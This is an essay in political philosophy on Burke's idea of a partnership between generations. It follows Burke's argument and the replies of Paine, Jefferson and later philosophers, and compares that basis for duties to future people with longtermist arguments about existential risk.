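# Burke's partnership between generations as a basis for obligations to the future

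## What did Burke mean by a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn?

Moral and political philosophers still debate what people alive today owe to those not yet born. The unborn cannot vote, bargain or complain, yet the living largely decide what sort of world they will be born into, and whether they will be born at all. Two modern terms are central to much of the current discussion. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, usually because so many people could live in it. An existential risk is a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by a collapse or lock-in from which humanity could not recover.

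Edmund Burke (1729–1797) was an Irish-born member of the British House of Commons. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he described society as a partnership that joins the living to the dead and to "those who are to be born". Writers now quote this sentence, but it comes in the middle of a polemic about revolution, property and the church, and is hard to interpret without that context.

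### The sermon and the reply

On 4 November 1789 Richard Price, a Protestant minister outside the Church of England, preached to the Revolution Society. This London club met every year to celebrate the Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced the Catholic king James II with William of Orange and his wife Mary. France was by then in a revolution of its own, and two days before the sermon the French National Assembly had confiscated the estates of the Catholic Church (Francis Canavan, *Burke and the French Revolution I*, 1999).

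In *A Discourse on the Love of Our Country*, Price named three principles of the Revolution of 1688: liberty of conscience; the right to resist power when it is abused; and the right of a people to choose its governors, to "cashier" (dismiss) them for misconduct and to frame a government for itself. Price stated the third principle in a single sentence. Burke divided it into the numbered list that his readers know as the "three rights" and attacked the items one by one.

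Burke did not read the sermon until January. He had already written a calm letter about France to Charles-Jean-François Depont, a young Frenchman who wanted Burke's assurance that the French were worthy of their new liberty. The sermon provoked a second letter to Depont, which grew into a book published on 1 November 1790. The Online Library of Liberty's *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2* prints it as one continuous letter, in which the argument about generations appears twice, about seventy pages apart.

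Burke first answered Price from history. He argued that the Parliament of 1689 had claimed no right to elect kings. It had bound "themselves, their heirs and posterities for ever" to a settled succession, and had departed from the hereditary line as little as it could. When that line later seemed likely to end, Parliament settled the crown on Sophia of Hanover because she was a granddaughter of James I. Burke admitted that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to set limits to the "mere abstract competence" of a Parliament at such a moment. He was concerned instead with the limits of its "moral competence". A king may abdicate for himself, for example, but he has no right to abdicate for the monarchy. Burke went on to apply the same distinction to generations. He assumed that the living have the power to wreck what they inherit, but denied that they have the right to.

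Price and Burke agreed that posterity matters. Price urged his hearers to pass the blessings of 1688 "to our posterity, unimpaired and improved". They also shared the idea of a trust. Price told the Society that rulers hold power as a trust from the people, but Burke thought the people were trustees too.

### Trustees and life-renters

Burke wrote that everyone with any share of power ought to feel "that they act in trust" and must account for their conduct to God, whom he called the "author and founder of society". He thought a people that rules itself needed this religious restraint even more than a king did, because it faced fewer other restraints. A king depends on soldiers, who may turn on him. A self-governing people largely carries out its own decisions, each member bears only a small share of the shame for what they do together, and nobody can punish them all.

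Burke moved from trusts to land law. He called the living "temporary possessors and life-renters" and said they must not suppose they have a right to "cut off the entail, or commit waste on the inheritance". Both phrases had exact meanings for his readers. A settlement might give a woman a farm with a house and a stand of old oaks for her lifetime, and then pass it to her descendants. She may live there, work the fields and keep the income. She may also cut wood for fuel, fences and repairs, provided she takes only what she needs at the time and uses it on the farm, but the timber, according to a legal text in the Maryland State Archives, "belongs to the inheritance". If she fells the oaks and sells them, she commits waste, which a law handbook on Chest of Books defines as "permanent and material injury to the inheritance". An entail keeps the farm in the family line by preventing the present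 holder from freely selling it or giving it away. Cutting off the entail removes that restriction, so the holder can sell the farm and leave the later heirs with nothing. English lawyers of Burke's day had a routine court procedure for cutting off entails.

The handbook adds that whoever creates a life estate may excuse the tenant in advance from liability for waste. For Burke, the living generation has no such exemption, because only God, to whom it must answer, could grant one.

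Burke set a high threshold for waste on a society. People commit it when they destroy "the whole original fabric" of their society at their pleasure, and so leave their successors "a ruin instead of an habitation". A society's poor state of repair does not excuse destroying it. Burke told Depont that the old French constitution had suffered "waste and dilapidation", but that its foundations and some of its walls still stood, and the French could have built on them.

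Burke thought that a generation that acted as the entire master and tore down its forefathers' institutions would teach its successors to do the same to its own work. No generation could then "link with the other", and people would become "little better than the flies of a summer". Lawyers would stop studying the accumulated law. Without stable property and offices, parents could not plan an education or a career for their children. By the time a teacher had finished training a pupil, the world would have changed its idea of what deserved respect, like a country forever altering its coinage. Learning and the practical trades would decay, and within a few generations the commonwealth would crumble into "the dust and powder of individuality".

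These predictions proved only partly right. Burke also forecast that "some popular general" would make himself master of the French republic, and Napoleon did so in 1799. But French science and letters did not sink into barbarism. The record supports Burke's view of what happens to political authority when a country discards its institutions much better than his view of what happens to knowledge and skill.

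### A contract that the living may not dissolve

Burke next adopted his opponents' favourite word and agreed that society is a contract, but he said it was nothing like "a partnership agreement in a trade of pepper and coffee", which merchants enter for a small profit and dissolve when they please. He called society a partnership "in all science", in all art, "in every virtue, and in all perfection". Because the ends of such a partnership "cannot be obtained in many generations", he concluded that the partners must include the dead who began the work and the unborn who will carry it on.

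Burke included the dead and the unborn because the partnership's work takes more than one generation. He did not suppose that the three parties had ever agreed to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism* article fairly criticizes him for caricaturing the social contract of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau as a passing convenience, though it allows that a contract across generations was a real departure from theirs. It also quotes the political theorist Iain Hampsher-Monk on the tactical advantage of a contract that includes the dead and the unborn, which "could hardly be renegotiated". Burke kept the language of contract but removed the right to withdraw consent, the part that radicals valued.

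Canavan argues that the partnership's binding force comes from its purposes. He grants that Thomas Paine was literally right to object that the dead and the unborn cannot impose obligations on the living. On his reading, people need civil society to develop their nature fully, so the structures that serve this end bind those born into them, whether or not they consented. The structures must have served this end and must still serve it, so age alone is not enough to make them binding.

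Burke called each state's contract "but a clause in the great primaeval contract of eternal society". He wrote that an "inviolable oath" sanctions this larger contract and holds every creature in its appointed place. Canavan takes the contract and the oath to mean the moral order of the world as God established it. The living did not make this order, so they cannot release themselves from it.

Burke's famous sentence about the partnership is theological because it was part of an argument for an endowed national church. He had announced a defence of four English establishments, the church, the monarchy, the aristocracy and the democracy, and had begun with the church. The trust, the entail and the partnership all belong to his account of why the English had "consecrated" their state by giving it an official religion. Immediately after stating the partnership, he discussed public worship, the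 clergy's hold over the education of the young, and the church's estates. He said the state was "the guardian only and the regulator" of these estates, whereas the French Assembly had just acted as the owner of church property in France. E. J. Payne, the Victorian editor of the volume, thought that no student of history would accept Burke's account of English feeling about the church as fair.

Scholars differ over how seriously to take Burke's religion. Canavan quotes Frank O'Gorman's judgement that Burke was "uninterested in the workings of the Divine power", and rejects it. These pages support Canavan's view, because in them the trustees answer to God, and God's order obliges people who never consented. Without God, the warning about the flies of a summer still stands, since it concerns causes and effects, but the obligation loses both the one to whom it is owed and the authority that makes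 it binding. Anyone who wants to keep the obligation has to replace both.

### Latent wisdom, reform and necessity

Some pages earlier, Burke gave a separate reason for caution with old institutions. He defended "prejudice", by which he meant a belief or feeling that people hold without having reasoned their way to it. Payne traced the thought to essays by Lord Chesterfield, who had observed that a prejudice may be true even though those who hold it have taken it on trust. Burke argued that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He used the term "latent wisdom" for the good sense in old customs and institutions, which their followers may be unable to state. In his view, a thoughtful person looks for the reason behind a custom and keeps the custom along with the reason, because habit moves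 people to act in an emergency when argument alone would leave them hesitating. Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, stresses that Burke defended only "just prejudice" and elsewhere called some prejudices antiquated.

Bushnell also sets out the sharpest objection to latent wisdom, which comes from the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule. The argument that old customs are wise because many minds shaped them resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability about majority votes. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the first person judges and the other hundred copy, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. A tradition consists largely of copying, so the more faithfully each generation follows the last, the less evidence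 its agreement adds that the custom is wise. Vermeule calls this the "Burkean paradox". He also says that circumstances may change faster than precedent can follow.

Bushnell replies that the quality of the minds matters, not their number, and that experience of established institutions has formed those minds. This corrects a reading of Burke that is cruder than his actual view, but a defender must still show that the institutions form good judgement and not merely agreement. Burke's own remarks on reform offer a better defence, because later minds do contribute something of their own where each generation tests a practice, mends it and passes it on.

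Burke did want reform. He wrote that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. He thought the idea of inheritance secures what a society has gained "without at all excluding a principle of improvement". In his account of 1688, Parliament changed only the "peccant part", the part at fault, and rebuilt it from the parts that were still sound. He asked reformers to approach the defects of the state as they would the wounds of a father.

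Burke also allowed one exception to the contract. A "first and supreme necessity", one that is "not chosen but chooses", can justify breaking up a political order. He said that such a necessity "admits no discussion, and demands no evidence", which makes it nearly useless as a test, since people in a real crisis usually disagree about whether the necessity exists. Earlier in the same book he was more candid, and called the line between obedience and resistance "faint, obscure, and not easily definable". Canavan points out that Burke also assumes that overthrowing a government dissolves society itself. Without that assumption, many revolutions would fall short of the waste Burke condemned.

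### Three claims that readers run together

Burke's passage on partnership contains at least three claims, and a reader can accept any of them without the others. People who quote the partnership sentence tend to treat the whole passage as one doctrine.

The duty not to ruin what one inherits comes from the trust and the entail. It forbids large-scale destruction but gives little guidance about any particular institution. A woman who inherits a farm may pull down a rotten barn, and probably should if it threatens the house.

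The presumption in favour of old institutions comes from their latent wisdom, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to change them. It could hold even for people who cared nothing about posterity and only wanted a government that worked. It can also conflict with the trustee's duty to later generations, since the trustee has to act against an old institution that endangers them. Vermeule's paradox weakens the presumption but does not affect the duty.

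Later admirers built this presumption into a creed, but the historian Richard Bourke (2018) argues in *What is conservatism?* that Burke founded no conservative doctrine. Burke spent his career as a Whig, mostly in opposition, working for one reform after another. Bourke cites research by Emily Jones that British conservatives did not adopt Burke as their own until the mid-1880s, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports another historian's view that they did so in the 1830s. In 1957 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington reduced Burke's thought to six maxims, among them that prejudice is superior to reason and that attempts to cure existing evils usually make things worse. Bourke finds that Burke held none of them in that form. Burke believed that long possession could give a government its title to rule, but not that it excused whatever the government then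 did. During the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor of British Bengal, Burke argued for judicial progress against the weight of tradition. Anyone who cites the partnership simply to show that an old arrangement should stay is relying on Huntington's version of Burke.

Burke's claim about motive is that "People will not look forward to posterity, who never look backward to their ancestors." He aimed it at innovators, whom he thought generally selfish and narrow in their views. This is a generalisation about psychology, and he offered no evidence for it beyond his opinion of the people he was attacking. Price is an awkward case for Burke because he wanted to overhaul parliamentary representation and abolish the religious tests for public office, and he also wanted posterity to inherit something better than he had. But Price was looking backward too when he said so, in an anniversary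 sermon giving thanks for events a century earlier.

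## How can the living owe anything to the dead or the unborn?

The pamphleteer Thomas Paine, Burke's most popular critic, thought that the dead, at least, have no claim on anybody. In *The Rights of Man* (1791), he denied that any generation has "a property in the generations which are to follow". He called the dead and the unborn "two nonentities, the one out of existence and the other not in", and asked what rule could let one of them control the other when they can never meet.

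Paine attacked Burke's claim that Parliament, in settling the crown after the Revolution of 1688, had bound the English and their posterity for ever. This claim is narrower than the idea of a partnership between generations. Paine granted that this Parliament had a delegated right to settle the government of its own day, but argued that nobody could have delegated to it a power over people who did not yet exist. He noted that English law did not let a parent control even a single child past the age of twenty-one. In his view, the Parliament that expelled James II for assuming powers nobody had given him then assumed such a power itself, over the unborn.

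Paine argued that old laws could still bind because the living leave them in force: "the non-repealing passes for consent". He thought their age added nothing to their authority. People who lived a thousand years ago were moderns in their day and had ancients of their own, so he wrote that an appeal to antiquity is "authority against authority all the way".

The same principle protects the unborn from the living. Paine wrote that the people of 1688 had no more right to dispose of the present generation than the present generation has to dispose of those who will live a hundred or a thousand years later. His remark about nonentities concerns the dead controlling the unborn, and reading it as a general rule that people who do not exist have no claims would remove the protection he had just given posterity.

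### Nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, had reached a similar position more than a year before the *Reflections* appeared. He wrote to James Madison on 6 September 1789 that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is the right to use and profit from something without damaging it for those who come next. Jefferson argued that a man's land stops being his when he dies, and that whoever takes it does so under society's rules. The man therefore has no natural right to load it with his debts. If he had such a right, he could "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come".

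Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's decisions may last. He began with an imaginary generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he worked out when most of the adults who made a decision would have died. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. Half of its 348,417 people over 21 would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could rightfully bind for longer.

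Jefferson gave the example of a French generation that borrows from lenders in Genoa, pays no interest for nineteen years and promises 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. That is roughly the yearly interest on a 5 per cent loan once nineteen years of unpaid interest have been added to the principal. The borrowers spend the money on food and drink, and die. Jefferson thought their successors owed the lenders nothing.

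Jefferson was stricter than Paine about consent. He argued that the living cannot always repeal a law they dislike, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct them. Their failure to repeal a law is therefore weak evidence that they accept it.

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that nature gives the living a title to the earth "in its natural State only". The dead had improved it, and their improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". Some debts also benefit posterity, such as those incurred to repel a conquest. He proposed that a generation should pass on no more debt than benefit. He also expected violent struggles if property rights lapsed every nineteen years, and he worried that a government so often revised would lose the favourable "prejudices" that age inspires. Burke's defence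 of prejudice appeared nine months later. Madison had the better argument, because earlier generations made most of what people inherit, including drained fields, harbours and courts.

Under both Jefferson's usufruct and Burke's entail, a woman who holds a farm for her lifetime may not strip it. The two differ over the authority of the person who left it to her. Under an entail, her grandfather's settlement still determines who gets the farm after her, and Burke wanted a state's advantages "locked fast as in a sort of family settlement". Under a usufruct, her grandfather's instructions have no force after his death. Jefferson listed entailed lands and church endowments among the things a nation may change.

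Jefferson's letter does much more to free the living from the dead than to restrain them on behalf of the unborn. He barred the living from passing down debts, but otherwise let them manage the earth and its produce "as they please, during their usufruct". The legal meaning of "usufruct" implies a duty to conserve the earth, but he did not argue for one.

### Duties that nobody chose

Burke responded in *An Appeal from the New to the Old Whigs* (1791; in *Burke's Writings and Speeches, Volume the Fourth*). He quoted pages of Paine without naming him, declined to refute him, and hinted that the criminal courts might do so instead. But he attacked the idea that obligation depends on consent.

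Burke wrote that the strongest moral obligations were "never the results of our option". A couple choose to marry but do not choose the duties marriage brings. Parents owe "a long train of burdensome duties" to children with whom they never made an agreement, and children have duties to parents they did not choose. He thought that people are born into their country in the same way, with both its benefits and its duties.

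This shows that a duty can exist without consent, which removes one objection to the partnership but does not prove that the partnership binds anyone. The example of parents also supports duties to later generations better than it supports authority over them. People who bring a child into the world and control the conditions the child will meet there plausibly owe that child care. It does not follow that they may direct the child's life permanently, and Paine pointed out that the law ends their control at twenty-one. Parents and children also share decades of life, whereas nobody alive today will meet a person born in 2400.

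### A partnership without a contract

Richard Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, tries to work out what the partners owe each other and why, though he calls his defence tentative. He treats a partnership as an enterprise that advances the partners' individual and shared interests, so they owe each other whatever respect for those interests requires. He compares society to a marriage rather than to a shared medical practice. The doctors will part when the practice stops serving their goals, but a married couple also want the marriage itself to last, because each can take on long projects only if they can rely on the other's support.

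In this scheme, the living have an interest in their collective well-being, though Dees admits that attributing this to a whole generation is a large assumption. The unborn have an interest in inheriting a world where a life worth living is possible, one without nuclear war or catastrophic climate change and with schools, the rule of law and enough stability to plan ahead. The dead have an interest in their legacy because they wanted others to carry on the work and customs they cared about.

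Dees gets from interests to obligations through a principle of reciprocity, by which he means moral consistency: "we should not impose on others obligations we ourselves will not undertake". A generation may expect its predecessors to have made sacrifices for it only if it will make them for its successors. This differs from indirect reciprocity, in which someone returns a benefit by helping a third party, as when heirs provide for their descendants in return for what their ancestors left them. The consistency principle applies to any generation that expects something of others, even if it has received no benefit.

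Dees concludes that each generation must leave the world at least as good as it found it, if it can, and somewhat better to compensate for the resources it used. What a generation can do depends on its circumstances. Stone Age people, for example, could not have provided a decent life for their successors. The generation that fought the Second World War passed on enormous debts, and he thinks its descendants are right not to resent them. People who burned fossil fuels before the 1990s may have the excuse of ignorance, but later generations do not. He is equally critical of the failure to prepare for the 2020 pandemic after the warnings of Ebola in 1976 and SARS in 2003.

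Consistency alone does not stop a generation from leaving a desert behind if it would not have blamed its ancestors for doing the same. It can easily give up that claim on its ancestors, because they have already made their sacrifices. The political philosopher John Rawls offers a better test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, he asked what rule of saving people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to and had to want all earlier generations to have followed the same rule. People who might live in the desert would be less willing to give up their claim. Dees can also appeal to the interests of the unborn, which do not depend on what the living expect of anyone. Consistency would then determine only how much sacrifice is fair.

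The duty towards the past is weaker. Dees values traditions because they may hold latent wisdom, they help people settle on one good path among many, and they connect a life to something that lasts longer. But he thinks a duty to follow them would let the dead dictate how the living live. In his view, the living must take a morally sound tradition into account, keep it if other things are equal, and drop it only after weighing what they would lose. He applies the same rule to projects such as space exploration, which should continue while they produce results but not merely because earlier people spent money on them.

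Dees presents this as a middle way between Paine and Burke, and describes Burke as wanting people "always to defer to the past". That is unfair to Burke, who praised the Parliament of 1689 for changing the faulty part of the constitution. Still, Burke would not have let the living abandon an institution just because they had thought about it carefully.

The partnership also extends, for now, only as far as the nation. Dees does not count modern Americans as members of the same society as the native peoples of 1450. A nation can change most of its customs and remain one partnership, as Quebec did when its rural, Catholic culture became urban and cosmopolitan. But the national limit fits poorly with his own examples of nuclear war and climate change, which would damage the inheritance of people everywhere. A partnership among Americans cannot explain what an American owes to the unborn of Bangladesh.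 Dees allows that other moral reasons may reach further, as did Burke, who wrote of "obligations to mankind at large" that come from no voluntary pact.

### Unenforceable and unsigned

Dees points out that the contract is unenforceable, since the offender is always gone by the time the injured party could complain. Any guardian for the unborn would have to be a living person and so would have a conflict of interest. The parties also never agreed to the terms. Dees accepts all this and gives up the language of contract. In his view, the obligations have authority only because they generally serve the interests of everyone involved.

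Critics who demand real consent also have trouble justifying majority rule. Madison observed that it rests on tacit assent. Without that assent, each person who came of age would have to agree expressly before any vote could bind them.

People are less likely to do their duty when no one enforces it, but that does not show that they have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals for constitutional limits, trustees and public offices that would represent future people. These might help, though living people would staff them and could abolish them.

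### Whether the dead have interests

Paine wrote that when a man dies, "his power and his wants cease with him". Dees disagrees, and appeals to ordinary judgement. If a woman asks to be buried beside her husband of fifty-five years and her family puts her in another crypt, most people think the family has wronged her. Dees says Adam Smith likewise wronged David Hume by failing to publish Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* as Hume had wished.

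The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson bases obligations to the dead on the interests of the living, so her argument does not depend on the dead being harmed. In her 2009 chapter *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity* (extracted at length on God and the Good Life, a University of Notre Dame website), she argues that living people have "lifetime-transcending interests" in things before their birth or after their death, such as their grandchildren's welfare, their reputation or the survival of a cause. She thinks a meaningful life is hard to imagine without any. But people cannot pursue such interests with confidence if they expect their survivors to lie about them or ignore their wishes. They therefore have reason to keep up a practice of honouring the wishes of the dead, and they cannot fairly claim its protection while refusing it to others.

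Thompson imagines an atheist whose fundamentalist Aunt Mabel wanted a Christian burial with all her organs intact. The atheist would prefer to donate the organs and cremate the rest, but also wants survivors to respect those preferences one day, and so has reason to bury Aunt Mabel as she asked. In another example, a city demolishes historic buildings that earlier citizens had preserved for posterity. Thompson argues that the demolition harms later citizens, even if they never miss the buildings, because it takes away their chance to value them.

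On this argument, the duty concerns the dead but protects the living, who need to trust their survivors. Someone might object that an undiscovered betrayal would damage no one's trust. Thompson can answer that the betrayer still takes unfair advantage of the practice. In *Obligations of Justice and the Interests of the Dead*, she gives the dead a more direct claim, arguing that their inability to have experiences is no reason to discount their concerns about later generations.

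### The non-identity problem

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem casts doubt on the duty to the unborn. A person's identity depends partly on which egg and sperm joined, and therefore on whether the parents met and when they conceived. Large policies change both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, the European student exchange scheme, may have led to more than a million births.

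Suppose a country burns its fossil fuels freely and leaves a hot, poor world to the people of 2200, whose lives are hard but still worth living. If it had burned less, different couples would have met and different people would be alive in 2200. Those who live in the damaged world cannot say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist.

Dees assumes that the nonidentity problem can be solved, without solving it himself, and points to two solutions that Parfit suggested in his last article. The first is that an outcome may be worse even though it is worse for nobody in particular. The second is that it may be worse for people in a wide sense because it is worse for people in general. The assumption is substantial, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* still ranks the problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

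The encyclopedia's article on intergenerational justice defends another solution, which is to change the definition of harm. Under this definition, an act can harm people if it brings them into existence below a level of well-being to which they are entitled, even if they could not have had a better life. This protects the people of 2200 if their well-being falls below that level. But it gives Dees less than he wants, because a rich generation could leave its successors much poorer than itself and still leave them enough.

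Burke's legal images suggest a further reply to Parfit. When a life tenant fells the oaks, the heir can complain, whoever the heir turns out to be. Suppose the tenant spent the timber money on a voyage and met her husband on board. Their son would not exist if she had left the trees standing, yet a court would hardly accept this as a defence if he sued over the ruined farm he inherited. The example shows that people already understand some duties as owed to whoever fills a position, though it does not refute Parfit, because one can still ask whether the court would be right.

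### Unjust inheritances

Some of what the dead leave behind deserves no protection. Dees's ancestor Thomas Jones was a wheelwright in the 35th Texas Cavalry of the slaveholding Confederacy. Dees has some respect for Jones but is ashamed of the association, and he sees no reason to carry on any tradition that came from him. The special reasons for keeping up a tradition have no force when it promotes something evil. Dees adds that Confederate soldiers believed passionately in their cause, so people today may be just as wrong about theirs and should not want their descendants to repeat the mistake.

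This answers the objection, but it further reduces the authority of tradition, because someone has to judge which traditions are morally sound and cannot do so from the traditions alone. Dees faces this problem when he asks whether the true American tradition is liberty and equality or rule by white Christian men. The history alone is ambiguous, since Jefferson declared all men equal and owned hundreds of slaves. Dees chooses liberty and equality, partly because they better fit the founding documents and the whole of American experience, and partly because they are morally superior.

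What the living owe the dead also depends on which of the dead are meant. The American dead include the people enslaved under the Confederacy, and respecting their interests means undoing what their owners built. An entail is a poor model here because it passes an estate down the family line regardless of how the family acquired it.

### Without Burke's God

Burke knew how much his argument depended on the living being answerable to God. He wrote in the *Appeal* that if there is no Supreme Ruler, no contract has any sanction "against the will of prevalent power", and people strong enough to defy their duties no longer have them. But he said this of every contract, including ordinary agreements between living people. An atheist who thinks she must repay a loan already disagrees with him, so his warning gives her no special reason to doubt duties between generations.

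She still needs to say to whom such duties are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Thompson and others, describes one answer that is close to Burke's idea of a trustee. On this view, the living owe respect to the valuable goods that their predecessors left to them and to later people, and to the projects that their contemporaries have begun for the future, so they must not wilfully destroy those goods or the social practices that make such projects possible. They owe this to past and present people, although future people benefit. The non-identity problem does not arise, because nothing the living do can change who their predecessors were.

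This duty is narrower than Burke's. It forbids wilful destruction but is less clear about slow neglect. It also cannot make the partnership indissoluble, as Burke wanted. Without God's order, the living have to weigh their ancestors' wishes against their own interests and those of their descendants, and neither the dead nor the unborn can take part in the decision.

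## How does this reason for protecting the future differ from longtermism?

Burke and longtermists both condemn a generation that ruins the world for its successors, but longtermists do so without mentioning the dead. They start with the people who could live in the future and ask how much anyone can do for them.

### The argument from numbers

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, break the standard argument for longtermism into three steps. First, future people matter morally, and their well-being counts no less because it comes later. Second, there could be vastly more of them than are alive today. Third, the living can sometimes predictably improve their prospects, most obviously by preventing human extinction. Anyone who accepts these steps and a weighty duty to do good arrives at some form of longtermism.

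Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, argued in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that well-being shouldn't count for less simply because it comes later. Some economists discount it for that reason. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, Ord said, an older brother's life would matter more than his younger brother's, even if both lives were equally long and contained the same experiences. At the same rate, someone born in a thousand years would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as someone born today.

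The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) concede in *The case for strong longtermism* that their argument fails at even a modest rate of this kind. Their lowest estimate of the future population is 10^14 (100 trillion) people, assuming that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts for 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each. Their main estimate is 10^24, because it allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds.

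Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 10^14 people to come, it saves 100 million lives in expectation (10^14 × 10^-6), meaning on average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The project will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but in the rare case where it prevents extinction, it saves all 10^14 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill compare such projects with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $100 spent on making advanced AI safe is worth 100 lives, even if only 10^14 people are to come. On the same population estimate, $100 saves only 0.00003 lives if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids and 0.02 if spent on preparing for pandemics, both fewer than nets save. So the case for putting the far future first depends on either a much larger population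 or the AI estimate, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI estimate.

The argument also works only if the danger passes. Schmidt and Barrett point out that preventing extinction now achieves little if the risk stays high afterwards. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, it would last about six more centuries on average. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 60 billion people, and the one-in-a-million project would save 60,000 lives instead of 100 million.

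The duty Burke describes does not depend on how many people will live in the future. A woman with a life interest in a farm may not fell its oaks, whether one heir or a thousand will follow her. Burke can therefore avoid much of the speculation about space and digital minds, but his argument gives little guidance on budgets. An asteroid strike does not count as waste, the legal term for damage a tenant causes to the property, because no tenant causes it. A trustee must also look after the property, but that duty does not determine how much to spend on a one-in-a-million risk.

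### Paying ancestors by providing for heirs

A person can accept both grounds. In the same interview, Ord took up Burke's phrase and said that humanity had succeeded through a "partnership of the generations". Without inherited knowledge, he said, nobody could make even a crude iron shovel. He called the living trustees of this inheritance and said that if they failed to pass it on, they would be the first of 10,000 generations to do so. Because they cannot return the benefit to the dead, they have to "pay it forward", which is a form of indirect reciprocity.

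Ord offered the partnership between generations as one of several independent reasons to prevent extinction. Others are the harm to everyone alive at the time and the possibility that Earth has the only intelligent life in the universe. The long-term future moves him most. Even so, he said he had always found it "a bit like a trick" to argue that a tiny chance of extinction matters enormously because the future could hold 10^30 people. He wanted anyone who accepted even one of the reasons to see that they had cause to act.

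Combining the reasons helps because one can hold when another fails. Someone who sees no loss in happy people never existing can still think that the living would betray their ancestors by letting humanity end. But indirect reciprocity may not extend as far into the future as the longtermist argument from the number of future people. Schmidt and Barrett suspect that such ties weaken between generations and may disappear in the far future. A defender can answer that each generation need only pass on its inheritance in a condition that allows the next to do the same. That is enough to make allowing extinction wrong, but it gives no one a reason to make people living a million years from now their main concern.

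### Aschenbrenner's Burkean longtermism

Other writers want to use Burke to correct or replace the argument from numbers. In *Burkean Longtermism*, a 2021 blog essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner professes "strong sympathies" with friends who think about quintillions of people across the galaxy, then sets out a different view in seven propositions. The first is that people should care deeply about the distant future because of what they will pass on to their own children's children. The other six are that they should value what they inherited and presume in favour of its habits and institutions; expect time to overturn many of their beliefs; trust experiment, competition and the correction of errors; distrust radical schemes to steer the long-run future; favour what has done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guard against the old threats of war, plague and tyranny; and remember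 how fragile civilisation is.

Aschenbrenner also worries about falling birth rates. He expects an ageing, childless society to lose interest in the distant future, and writes that "our sterility threatens the intergenerational compact itself".

Aschenbrenner supports his distrust of grand schemes by imagining a medieval longtermist, who might have concluded that the best plan was to spread fundamentalist Christianity by violence. Greaves and MacAskill discuss nearly the same example and reply that people have to act on the information they have, and can reserve some probability for possibilities they have not thought of. This may show that the medieval planner was rational, but Aschenbrenner is concerned with limiting the damage when rational people are wrong. Longtermists can share that concern. Schmidt and Barrett, for example, suggest building institutions that are good at learning rather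 than working from a blueprint for the distant future.

Most of the seven propositions are about how little planners know, so someone who accepts the argument from numbers could accept them too. Only the first offers a different reason to care about the future. Aschenbrenner ended by recommending "a more patient longtermism", but his later writing on AI is impatient. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) describes his 2024 proposal that the US government take over the leading AI laboratories.

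### Attachment to what already exists

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, disagrees with longtermists about why people should care about the future. His *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) argues that some of the strongest reasons come from "our existing evaluative attachments" and a disposition to preserve what people already value. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain his four kinds of reason. People have an interest in the future because work such as medical research would lose much of its point if humanity were about to end. They love humanity and would grieve for it. They value things such as art and friendship, and valuing something includes wanting it to continue. They also depend on future people to give their projects meaning, much as future people depend on them for decent conditions.

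In a University of Oxford lecture, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), Scheffler compared this disposition with the conservatism of the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even where something of greater value could replace it. A college with a fine old chapel, for example, has some reason to keep it even if an architect could replace it with a slightly finer one. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, Cohen argued that a thing may matter because of its relationship to particular people, or as the particular thing it is. He also argued that people should accept some things as given without trying to reshape them. While Cohen used the bias to protect existing things from better replacements, Scheffler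 applies it to the future, since songs and friendships survive only if there are people to carry them on.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a psychological explanation of the bias. People become attached to the valuable things in their lives, and breaking the attachment hurts. But Quigley finds that they also become attached to things of roughly neutral value, so attachment alone is weak evidence that something deserves to last. A reason based on this pain would also disappear once nobody was attached, so it is a poor basis for concern about the distant future.

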